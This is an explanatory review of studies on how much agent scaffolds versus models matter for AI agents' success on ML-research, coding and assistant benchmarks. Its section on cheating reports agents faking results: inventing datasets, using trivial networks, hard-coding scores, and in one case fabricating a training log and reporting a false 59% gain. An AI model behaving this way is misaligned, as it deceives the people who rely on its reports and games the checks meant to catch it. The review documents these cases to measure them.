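The six-hour scores also show how far apart the three measures can be. To calculate explained variation, start with the average of all four scores, which is 24.5%. The search scaffold averages 32.05% over the two models and the plain scaffold 16.95%, so each is 7.55 points from the overall average. In the same way, each model is 2.85 points from it. The interaction moves each score by another 18.8 / 4 = 4.7 points. The scaffold's share of the variation is then

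7.55² / (7.55² + 2.85² + 4.7²) ≈ 65%

The model's share is 9%, and the remaining 25% belongs to the interaction.

These four scores support three different summaries, all correct. Scaffolds explain 65% of the variation between agents. The better scaffold removes 27% of GPT-5's failures and 8% of Claude's. About two-thirds of attempts fail even in the better scaffold.

The 65% is the least stable of these figures. With the 12-hour scores, the scaffold's share falls to 34%, the model's rises to 18%, and the interaction between them accounts for almost half. Adding a much weaker third model to the study would raise the model's share further, even though the results of the existing runs would stay the same.

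Some failures can also be fixed by changing either the scaffold or the model, so they can't be attributed to just one. Switching GPT-5 from the plain scaffold to the search scaffold removes 27% of its failures. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude in the plain scaffold removes 17%. Making both changes removes 23%, which is less than changing the scaffold alone.

### Where did GPT-5's gain come from?

Extra computing doesn't explain GPT-5's gain from the search scaffold. GPT-5 used slightly fewer tokens per run with it (10.3 million, down from 11.2 million) and finished sooner (after 2.4 hours on average, down from 4.2). Claude gained much less, although its token use rose from 1.1 million to 9.0 million. Claude's search runs in the 12-hour test ended after 0.8 hours on average, so we can learn little from them about the value of longer runs.

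There are other reasons to be careful with the 24.5-point gain. Moukpe and colleagues built the search scaffold themselves and set its limits to suit each task. They didn't remove its parts one at a time, so the gain could come from the tree, the analysis of failures, the handling of memory or better prompts. The low bar for success also adds noise. On one forecasting task, GPT-5's result counted as a success because it beat the published error by about 0.02%, which could be luck in a single training run.

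Oddly, 17 of GPT-5's 18 successful six-hour runs in the plain scaffold were on the first 24 tasks in alphabetical order. GPT-5 succeeded in one of 96 runs on the other 24 tasks, although Claude did about equally well on both halves in the same scaffold. GPT-5's search runs averaged 0.6 hours on the first half and 4.1 hours on the second.

Alphabetical order should have little to do with difficulty, so the settings or the machines may have changed partway through the study. If a fault lowered GPT-5's scores in the plain scaffold on the second half of the tasks, the 24.5-point gain is an overestimate. The gain on the first half alone is 17.7 points.

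### Cheating in the plain scaffold

Moukpe and colleagues checked every run for cheating by scanning the code and training files automatically and having a language model read the full log. In the plain scaffold, they flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour runs and 10.9% of GPT-5's. With 12 hours, the rates were 47.9% for Claude and 9.4% for GPT-5. They flagged no runs in the search scaffold.

The researchers sorted 45 flagged runs by type of cheating. The most common type was replacing the real dataset with invented data (23 runs). In 15 runs, the agent swapped the required network for a trivial one, and in 12 it wrote the desired score directly into the code. The researchers did not measure how often their checks miss cheating or flag honest work.

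It can be hard to assign a failure to one cause. In one run, Claude had to predict a property of molecules. It spent more than four hours trying to get the published code working, but packages were missing and training kept timing out. Eventually, loading PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, made the program hang. Claude then wrote a program that generated random data centred on the published error, faked the training record and padded the saved file to pass the size check. It reported a 59% improvement. The hang was an infrastructure fault and the model invented the data, but Claude might have admitted failure if the scaffold had let it report a dead end.

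Cheating also affects the comparison of success rates. The task-by-task results suggest that flagged runs normally counted as failures. The clearest exception in the six-hour runs is a task on finding defects in industrial products, where all four of Claude's runs in the plain scaffold were flagged but still counted as successes, with an average score of zero. Without those four, Claude's success rate there would be 22.4% across all tasks, and its gain from the search scaffold would rise to 7.8 points.

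Some flagged runs might have succeeded honestly if the agent had kept working. This can't explain all of GPT-5's gain from the search scaffold, because even if all 21 of its flagged runs had succeeded, its rate in the plain scaffold would have been 20.3%, well below the 33.9% it reached in the search scaffold. For Claude, the same assumption gives a plain scaffold rate of about 56%, far above its 30.2% in the search scaffold. The search scaffold might therefore help Claude mainly by preventing cheating, but identifying which feature is responsible would require testing its parts separately.

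### Why remaining failures are only an upper bound

With GPT-5 in the search scaffold, 66.1% of six-hour runs failed. This is an upper limit on the share of failed runs attributable to the model, because a third scaffold might remove more failures, and testing another scaffold can't increase the number that persist in all of them.

The number of tasks that GPT-5 never solved shows the same thing:

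| GPT-5 runs included | Attempts per task | Tasks never solved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold, 6 hours | 4 | 39 |
| Search scaffold, 6 hours | 4 | 18 |
| Both scaffolds, 6 hours | 8 | 17 |
| Both scaffolds, 6 and 12 hours | 12 | 15 |

Someone who had tested only the plain scaffold would have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't do 39 of the tasks. But the later rows also include more attempts, so some of the decline in that number is due to luck.

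Claude solved eight of the 17 tasks that GPT-5 never solved in six hours. It solved three of those eight in the search scaffold, where the researchers found no cheating, so at least those three were possible with the tools and time available. Seven of the 48 tasks went unsolved under every combination of model, scaffold and time limit, but even those failures may not reflect the models' ability. The people who checked the repositories had only 15 to 20 minutes for each one, which was enough to confirm that training would start but not that the code could reproduce the published result. If a published result is wrong or depends on a missing setting, even a capable agent can fail to beat it.

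*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of CORE-Bench, shows how far the upper bound can be from the truth. The study corrected the benchmark and ran three models in three scaffolds each. GPT-5.4 failed 49% of the 39 tasks when run in CORE-Agent but only 5% in Codex. With the best scaffold for each task, neither GPT-5.4 nor Opus 4.5 failed any. A researcher who used only CORE-Agent would have blamed GPT-5.4 for failures it could avoid in another scaffold.

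That result probably overstates what scaffolds can do, because it counts only the best of several attempts at each task. A second run in the same scaffold might also have fixed some of the failures. Choosing the best scaffold for each task on DeltaML-Bench has the same problem, yet it lowers GPT-5's failure rate only from 66.1% to 64.1%.

The two benchmarks probably differ because a CORE-Bench agent only has to run existing code and report the results, while a DeltaML-Bench agent also has to find an improvement. Better tools make it easier to run experiments, but the model still has to come up with a good idea to test.

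Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failures by cause. In CORE-Agent, agents most often calculated the wrong quantity (14 of 26 failures). In OpenCode, they mostly ran out of time after repeated failed repairs, couldn't install the required software, or gave up. The same model can therefore fail for different reasons in different scaffolds, even at the same success rate. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

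Some failures came from the benchmark itself rather than the model or the scaffold. The researchers found errors in 15 of the original benchmark's 45 tasks, including wrong reference answers and impossible tasks. They noticed these only after agents became good enough to reach the faulty step. Agents are still far from that point on most machine learning research benchmarks, so the remaining failures there may hide similar errors.

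### Explained variation across many benchmarks

Two teams have estimated explained variation using a much larger set of results, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It covers nine benchmarks in areas including web browsing, customer service, programming and scientific computing, and usually tests each model with both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data on 18 models to study price-performance, the score an agent achieves for a given cost. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which together accounted for about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffold's name improved the prediction more than adding the model's name did.

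In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving with roughly two years of falling prices for AI models. But the effects varied by model. On GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, some models became cheaper and more accurate in the specialised scaffold, while others got worse. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% if the order were random.

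The finding that scaffolds explain more than models applies after accounting for price, which already captures part of the difference between models because better models usually cost more. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a scaffold is good or its benchmark is easy. Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere, and that a different general scaffold would have changed the results.

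Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied success without adjusting for price. They used 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard and modelled each agent's chance of solving a task as

log-odds of success = average + benchmark + task + model + scaffold + interactions

Scaffolds accounted for 4.0% of the variation in the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. Models accounted for 3.2%, and the analysis gave about even odds on which share was really larger. Each share is the factor's variance divided by the total, including random noise. The benchmark and the task together accounted for about 60%, so an agent's success depends far more on which task it gets than on either the model or the scaffold.

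The estimates for single benchmarks are even less certain. These are the results for the two that most resemble research work, with two ways of fitting the same equation:

| Benchmark | Method | Scaffold's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Standard | 4.7% | 13.4% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Bayesian | 18.0% | 11.3% |
| ScienceAgentBench | Standard | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| ScienceAgentBench | Bayesian | 25.8% | 2.0% |

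On CORE-Bench Hard, whether the model or the scaffold appears to matter more depends on the statistical method. The leaderboard has only three scaffolds for that benchmark and two for ScienceAgentBench, which tests programs for analysing scientific data. These are too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary in general. With so little data, the Bayesian method's result depends heavily on its initial assumption about the likely size of each effect.

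Gundlach and colleagues' most relevant finding for research tasks is that, on ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own program consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. Other studies also found that running and repairing code helps, but the benchmark's tasks don't require days of experiments or an improvement on a published method.

### Similar pass rates, very different token use

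In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source coding agents on 50 command-line tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. They measured efficiency by dividing all the tokens an agent used, including on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved.

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
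|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance. Token use differed about 40-fold.

Part of that 40-fold gap may come from how the tools count tokens. Goose's total averages only about 700 tokens per turn, which seems too low for an agent that resends its history to the model every turn. Vats and Golev mention token accounting and the amount of text each tool adds to the prompt as possible causes.

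Each scaffold tended to fail in its own way with both models. Agents in OpenHands-SDK often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, while those in OpenCode more often ran out of time. The test's rules caused some of this difference, since OpenCode had a time limit but no turn limit. The type of failure also depended on the model. In Goose, MiniMax reached the turn limit on eight tasks and Qwen on one.

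With one run per task, the study can't show whether an 8-point gap comes from the scaffold or from chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured chance variation by running the same agents again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. On 45 difficult programming tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

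Some scaffold effects were still real, but they depended on the model. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply reached its maximum length and OpenCode did not. Reaching that limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. On the 45 difficult tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) also found a significant interaction between model and scaffold on general assistant tasks, according to Liu and Han.

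These results seem to conflict with those of Hardy and colleagues, who estimated an 84% probability that task-by-task results vary more with the scaffold than with the model. The choice of scaffolds may explain the difference. Liu and Han compared three coding agents that all give the model a shell and let it choose each step, while the leaderboard includes scaffolds with very different tools and procedures. The large effect for GPT-5 on DeltaML-Bench also came from comparing two quite different designs.

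Neither coding study is strong evidence about long machine learning experiments. Only eight of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks involved machine learning. Agents succeeded in 9 of 16 attempts at these tasks in Goose, 9 of 16 in OpenCode, and 7 of 16 in OpenHands-SDK, a difference that two lucky runs could produce. A 15-minute limit also leaves no time for the decisions that matter most in research, such as when to abandon a method after hours of training. Because coding tests usually score a single final answer, they don't measure the selection gap.

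The token differences may also matter less in research. In Brilliantov and colleagues' day-long runs, renting the GPU cost more than using the model, so a scaffold that wastes tokens but makes better use of the GPU could still be cheaper.

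## Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

Some people expect the gap between elaborate and simple scaffolds to shrink as models improve. A weak model needs software that makes it repair a crash, keep its best script and use all of its time, while a strong model may do these things unprompted. Others expect the gap to grow, because better models can make more use of a richer scaffold. For example, a record of past experiments only helps a model that can work out what the results mean.

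Earlier results are mixed. In Brilliantov and colleagues' September 2026 study, MLEvolve's tree search clearly beat a lightly extended coding agent only with the weakest model, and METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over simpler loops. On DeltaML-Bench, however, the search scaffold helped GPT-5 far more than Claude Sonnet 4. The advantage of AIRA₂'s ReAct agents also shrank, but with longer runs rather than a better model. A direct test must run the same scaffolds with a weaker and a stronger model.

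### Three scaffolds with two Gemini models

The most direct test on machine learning tasks comes from Google's *MARS*, which tested AIDE, AIRA-dojo and its own scaffold, also called MARS, with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each agent had 24 hours and one A100 GPU for each of MLE-bench's 75 tasks, with three runs per task.

MARS is a Monte Carlo tree search with three additions. It has the model split each solution into separate files, which it can test and edit one at a time. On MLE-bench Lite, the best solutions averaged 6.7 files and about 1,100 lines of code, compared with one file and 475 lines without this feature. After each experiment, MARS also has the model compare the new solution with the best one so far and write a lesson about which change made the difference. Later prompts include the 30 most recent lessons. Finally, the search favours fast solutions:

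reward = G × (t / L)^(−0.07)

Here G is the validation score rescaled to the range 0 to 1, t is the running time and L is the time limit. A solution that takes an hour gets a reward about 10% higher than one with the same score that takes four hours.

The table gives medal rates in percent, with standard errors:

| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gain from the newer model (points) |
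|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 2.5 | 9.3 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4 ± 1.2 | 37.8 ± 2.5 | 13.4 |
| MARS | 43.1 ± 1.6 | 56.0 ± 1.5 | 12.9 |

MARS led AIDE by 20.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 23.6 with Gemini 3 Pro. Its lead over AIRA-dojo barely changed, going from 18.7 points to 18.2. The scaffold also mattered more than the model here, since MARS with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both older scaffolds with Gemini 3 Pro.

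The model–scaffold interaction, meaning the change in MARS's lead between models, is 12.9 − 9.3 = 3.6 points against AIDE, with a standard error of about 3.4. Against AIRA-dojo it is −0.5 points, with a similar standard error. These results rule out a collapse in MARS's lead, but not a change of several points in either direction.

Failed submissions explain why MARS's lead over AIDE appears to grow with the newer model. The newer model raised AIRA-dojo's rate of valid submissions from 83.6% to 98.2%, but AIDE's barely changed (84.4%, then 82.7%). If AIDE had matched MARS's rate of valid submissions with each model, and the same share of its valid submissions had won medals as actually did, MARS would have led by 17.3 points with both models.

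Some of what MARS adds, such as keeping notes and dividing code into files, looks like work a better model could do unprompted. But its memory of lessons is only useful if the lessons are right, which takes a capable model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the 3,611 lessons that Gemini 3 Pro wrote, and it judged that 88% correctly identified what had changed the score. They then read 20 of the lessons themselves and agreed with 90%. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote worse lessons, the memory would have become more valuable with Gemini 3 Pro while other parts became less valuable. Comparing whole scaffolds can't separate those two effects.

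The stable overall lead also hides opposite changes on easy and harder tasks:

| MLE-bench tasks | Lead over AIDE, 2.5 Pro | Lead over AIDE, 3 Pro | Lead over AIRA-dojo, 2.5 Pro | Lead over AIRA-dojo, 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity (Lite) | 31.8 | 21.2 | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Medium complexity | 14.9 | 26.3 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| High complexity | 15.5 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 6.7 |

MARS's lead over both rivals fell by about a third on the Lite tasks but grew on medium-complexity tasks. With three runs per task, the change in its lead over AIDE is only about 1.3 standard errors on Lite and 2.1 on medium tasks, so neither change is firmly established. The pattern would make sense if better models can solve easy tasks with less scaffolding but can benefit from more of it on hard ones. It could also be partly a ceiling effect in medal rates.

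### The ceiling problem

A scaffold's gain in percentage points depends on the model's starting score. For example, a scaffold might multiply the odds of winning a medal (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.5. A model that wins half the time has odds of 1. The scaffold raises them to 1.5, so the medal rate rises 10 points to 60% (1.5 / 2.5). A model that wins 90% of the time has odds of 9. The scaffold raises them to 13.5, so the medal rate rises only 3.1 points to 93.1% (13.5 / 14.5).

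| Medal rate before | Medal rate after | Gain (points) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 31% |

A scaffold can seem to matter less or more as models improve, depending on the measure. If a new model raises the starting success rate from 50% to 90% and the scaffold's effect on the odds of success stays the same, its gain in percentage points falls by more than two-thirds, but it removes a larger share of the remaining failures.

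Small gains near the top are also harder to detect. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 390 attempts per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, but about 1,280 for a difference between 90% and 93.1%. A study of fixed size is therefore more likely to find no significant difference with a stronger model, even if the scaffold's effect on the odds of success hasn't changed. Faulty tasks make the problem worse by lowering the highest possible score. If two of 22 tasks are impossible, no scaffold can lift a model above 90.9%.

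The ceiling doesn't fully explain MARS's smaller lead over AIDE on the Lite tasks:

| MLE-bench tasks | Model | Odds multiplied by | AIDE's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity (Lite) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 50% |
| Low complexity (Lite) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.6 | 45% |
| Medium complexity | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 18% |
| Medium complexity | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.1 | 36% |

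The lead on Lite shrinks in points and on both of these measures, though much less in failures removed than in points. The lead on medium-complexity tasks grows on every measure. AIDE started at only 18% on those tasks, so they leave far more room to see a scaffold's effect.

### Weak and strong models in two kinds of scaffold

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) tested a wider range of models, nine in total, on MLE-bench Lite in its own research scaffold and in a general coding agent. In the paper's own runs, each agent had 12 hours and one H200 GPU per task.

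Like AIDE, their scaffold stores every solution in a tree, but the model chooses which branch to work on. The scaffold also gives the model tools to look up old experiments, discard a solution whose score seems unreliable, and change its planned submission. They used Codex as the general agent for MiniMax M3 and the two GPT models, and Claude Code for the other models.

| Model | Research scaffold (%) | General coding agent (%) | Difference (points) |
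|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9 | 42.4 | −4.5 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4 | 47.0 | −7.6 |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0 | 36.4 | +10.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2 | 54.5 | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 68.2 | +4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7 | 77.3 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3 | 72.7 | +4.5 |
| MLExpert | 72.7 | 69.7 | +3.0 |

The last row is a model the researchers trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The differences show no clear trend with model strength. The average absolute difference is 7.6 points for the three small models without that training and 5.5 points for the five larger ones, and both groups include positive and negative differences.

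The data are too noisy to show a moderate trend. The larger models had one run per scaffold, so one more medal raises a score by 4.5 points, and most of the differences between their two scores are that size. The small models had three runs, but even Nex-N2.5-mini's 10.6-point difference is only 1.5 standard errors. The coding-agent scores for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from another paper, whose conditions may have differed.

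The two kinds of scaffold are also similar in that both let the model decide what to do next. MARS and AIDE control the search themselves, and they differ from each other in memory, code structure and search policy. Du and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence on whether the gap between elaborate and simple scaffolds is closing. The models still differ widely, with medal rates in the research scaffold spanning 39 points from the weakest model to the strongest, about three times the largest difference between scaffolds.

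### Programming tasks

Studies of programming tasks have compared more models from the same families, but these tasks don't involve long training runs or noisy validation scores. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in open-source software. The OpenHands scaffold solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks than the minimal mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5.5 points more with Claude Sonnet 4. Between the same two models, SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

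A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain this decline. OpenHands multiplied the odds of success by 1.77 with the older Claude model and by 1.28 with the newer one, and it removed 29% of failures with the older model and 16% with the newer one. These are leaderboard entries, so settings other than the scaffold may also have changed.

Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a separate bug-fixing benchmark. They used five Qwen and five DeepSeek models with extended reasoning turned off. OpenCode's lead narrowed from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max, a change of ten tasks.

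The DeepSeek models followed a different trend, with the gain from OpenCode rising and then falling. OpenCode barely helped the early DeepSeek-R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and barely helped V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be good enough to operate a complex scaffold, but that a very good one can solve many of the same tasks without it. If so, both expectations are right at different stages of model improvement, and a study of only two models could find either a rise or a fall in the gain.

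On two programming benchmarks that are more open-ended, scaffold gains instead grew as models improved. ProgramBench gives the agent a working program and has it write new source code that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines. GitTaskBench has the agent use code from existing repositories to do practical tasks. On both, OpenCode helped the later models in each family but not the weaker ones. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. A limit of 300 steps per task may have helped OpenCode, which can make several tool calls in one step.

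To find out what these strong models still gained from, Hu and colleagues added single parts to mini-SWE-agent. They measured each part's effect on the ProgramBench score:

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max (points) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading and editing tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents specialised for the task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of old history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All additions together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

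Subagents with general roles, such as architecture design or test writing, lowered both models' scores. The specialised subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new version and reviewed the work before submission.

The specialised subagents seem to have helped the models use their effort more sensibly. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, the plain agent ran the original program 133 times and passed only 25% of the tests. With all the additions, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the plain agent investigated too little. It ran the original three times and passed 62% of the tests, but with all the additions it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%. Even a strong model can therefore misjudge how much to investigate before it starts building, a decision that also arises in machine learning research.

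Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for why bug fixing differs from these tasks. Fixing a bug usually follows a familiar routine and changes only a few files, so there is less for a scaffold to organise. Developers may also have trained recent models heavily on bug fixing, in which case the models would have learned the routine that a scaffold provides.

### General assistant tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. It compared ReAct with two designs that plan first. In one, a planner, an actor and a rater work in turn. In the other, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out. The tasks were general assistant questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent attempted every question three times.

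For the three Claude models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was:

| Model | Easier questions (points) | Harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction that scaffold gains shrink as models improve held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, gained the most from the scaffold. It answered 84% of the harder questions correctly with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. The gap was smaller for other companies' strongest models, at 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5.

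These figures exclude attempts interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's web tools. Counting those attempts as failures reduces Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. Neither method is clearly right. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, so counting the interrupted attempts as failures lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to their design. Excluding those attempts could inflate their scores if the fault occurred mainly on hard questions.

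The scaffolds also had different tools, with a web browser in ReAct and a search tool and text editor in both planning designs. Across both levels, Opus's odds of success were about 3.3 and 3.6 times as high with the two planning designs as with ReAct. The planning designs are organised quite differently, so their similar results suggest that the tools they shared may explain much of the gain. The 28 points therefore measure the effect of the whole scaffold on a strong model, but they aren't good evidence that planning stages help strong models.

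### How the measure can create a trend

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, November 2026), a study of very small models, shows that whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve can depend on which scaffolds a researcher compares. Wang and Huang ran five scaffolds on 18 office, coding and research tasks. Their four main models had between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. A program scored each agent's output files from 0 to 1. The researchers' own scaffold, Mingbird, had the highest average score with every model.

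They then measured the scaffold's effect in four ways:

| Measure | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst scaffold | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | Slight rise |
| The same, without mini-SWE-agent | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.32 | None |
| Mingbird minus Goose | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Slight fall |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.07 | Clear fall |

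Only the last trend is statistically distinguishable from zero. It is a fall of 0.59 for every tenfold increase in model size, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.84.

Each of these patterns can be explained without assuming that better models need less help. The small models' replies often broke mini-SWE-agent's formatting rules, so that scaffold scored close to zero with most of them, and the gap between best and worst grows because the best scaffold improves. With the largest model, Mingbird and Goose both got perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, which limits how far apart their overall scores can be. The 3.7B model comes from a different family, and one scaffold scored zero with it, which produces a peak in the middle. The best rival also changed, from Goose with the smallest model to a minimal scaffold called pi with the others. The clear fall in the last row mostly reflects pi's rise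 from 0.17 to 0.89.

The run records are more informative than the trends. With the smallest model in pi, one agent tried to list a folder 274 times, using the same command 273 times. Each failure added another error message to the history until the context window was full. Mingbird blocks repeated calls like these. Switching off one of its blocking rules lowered the smallest model's average by 0.41, though with one run per task this is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. A better model should not need this kind of help. Blocking repeated calls is also much more basic than anything MARS or AIRA₂ adds, so results from these tiny models are weak evidence about research scaffolds.

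### Training the skills into the model

Training can also teach a model to do a scaffold's work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the more successful choices more likely. If the tasks are machine learning experiments, the model can learn to make decisions that AIDE makes with fixed rules, such as when to debug, when to change method and which solution to keep.

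Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks. The model wrote each whole solution in one reply, with no search tree. After one to three days of training on eight GPUs, it scored 22% higher on average than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the AIDE scaffold.

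The comparison strongly favoured the small model. Yang and colleagues trained it using its test score as the reward, then reported the highest test score from 128 final attempts. AIDE had no access to test scores and had to choose which solution to submit. The 12 tasks were also ones where the small model could already produce a valid solution. The experiment shows that training can replace search when feedback is plentiful, but a user with a new dataset has no test labels to train on.

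They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to avoid slow experiments, because fast scripts finish sooner and supply more training examples. On one text classification task, the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored better. Yang and colleagues corrected this by weighting each attempt in proportion to its running time.

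Slow experiments are the main obstacle to this kind of training. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 848 artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the average script's running time from 196 seconds to 14. Runs earned 0.1 for the correct reply format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median score, and a further 0.2 for reaching bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold, up to a total of 1.0. A run that earned a bronze medal and kept to the format throughout would therefore receive 0.7.

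They trained Qwen3 models in a ReAct loop and tested them in other scaffolds too. These are the medal rates on MLE-bench Lite before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | ReAct (%) | AIDE (%) | AIRA (%) | Gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 18.2 | 27.3 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 22.7 | 31.8 | 22.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
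| Qwen3-30B-A3B, after | 27.3 | 13.6 | 27.3 | 13.6 |

The training helped in five of the six cases, so the models learned something that works outside the ReAct loop. But it halved the gap between scaffolds for the 14B model and tripled it for the 30B model. Each score appears to come from a single run of 22 tasks, where one medal changes the score by 4.5 points, so the changes in the gap may be chance. Even so, these changes show that a model can improve without becoming less dependent on its scaffold.

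Training by imitation can even increase that dependence. Zhou and colleagues also trained the models on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 60 tasks. On MLE-Dojo, a larger set of Kaggle tasks, run in that benchmark's own scaffold, this training lowered the 30B model's rate of valid submissions from 71.0% to 17.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.9%. In AIDE, the imitation-trained model's rate rose slightly, from 59.7% to 66.1%. The model may have copied habits that worked in one scaffold but failed in another, much like the commercial models that do worse outside their maker's coding tool.

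Du and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning on real tasks. They trained MLExpert first on general coding records and then on 636 selected records of other models' research work. When a run got much worse after its best submission, they cut off the later part so the model wouldn't learn from it. In the reinforcement learning stage, every decision between one experiment's result and the next received the same reward. That reward depended on the medal level and whether the score had improved since the last valid submission.

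| Training stage | Medal rate on MLE-bench Lite (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9 |
| After general coding records | 47.0 |
| After machine learning research records | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7 |

How much of the run each reward covered made a large difference. When Du and colleagues rewarded only the result of the whole run, training lowered the medal rate from 62.1% to 56.1% with one standard method and to 60.6% with another. A long run contains so many decisions that it is hard to tell from the final score which of them were good.

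About four-fifths of the total gain carried over to Claude Code, where the model's medal rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%. On a task to identify birds from recordings, the final model started with a standard decision-tree method, then used features from a pretrained audio network, and then fine-tuned a larger audio model. Its score rose from 0.58 to 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The version without reinforcement learning started at 0.60 and reached 0.88. Both versions used the same scaffold, so the more persistent search came from the model.

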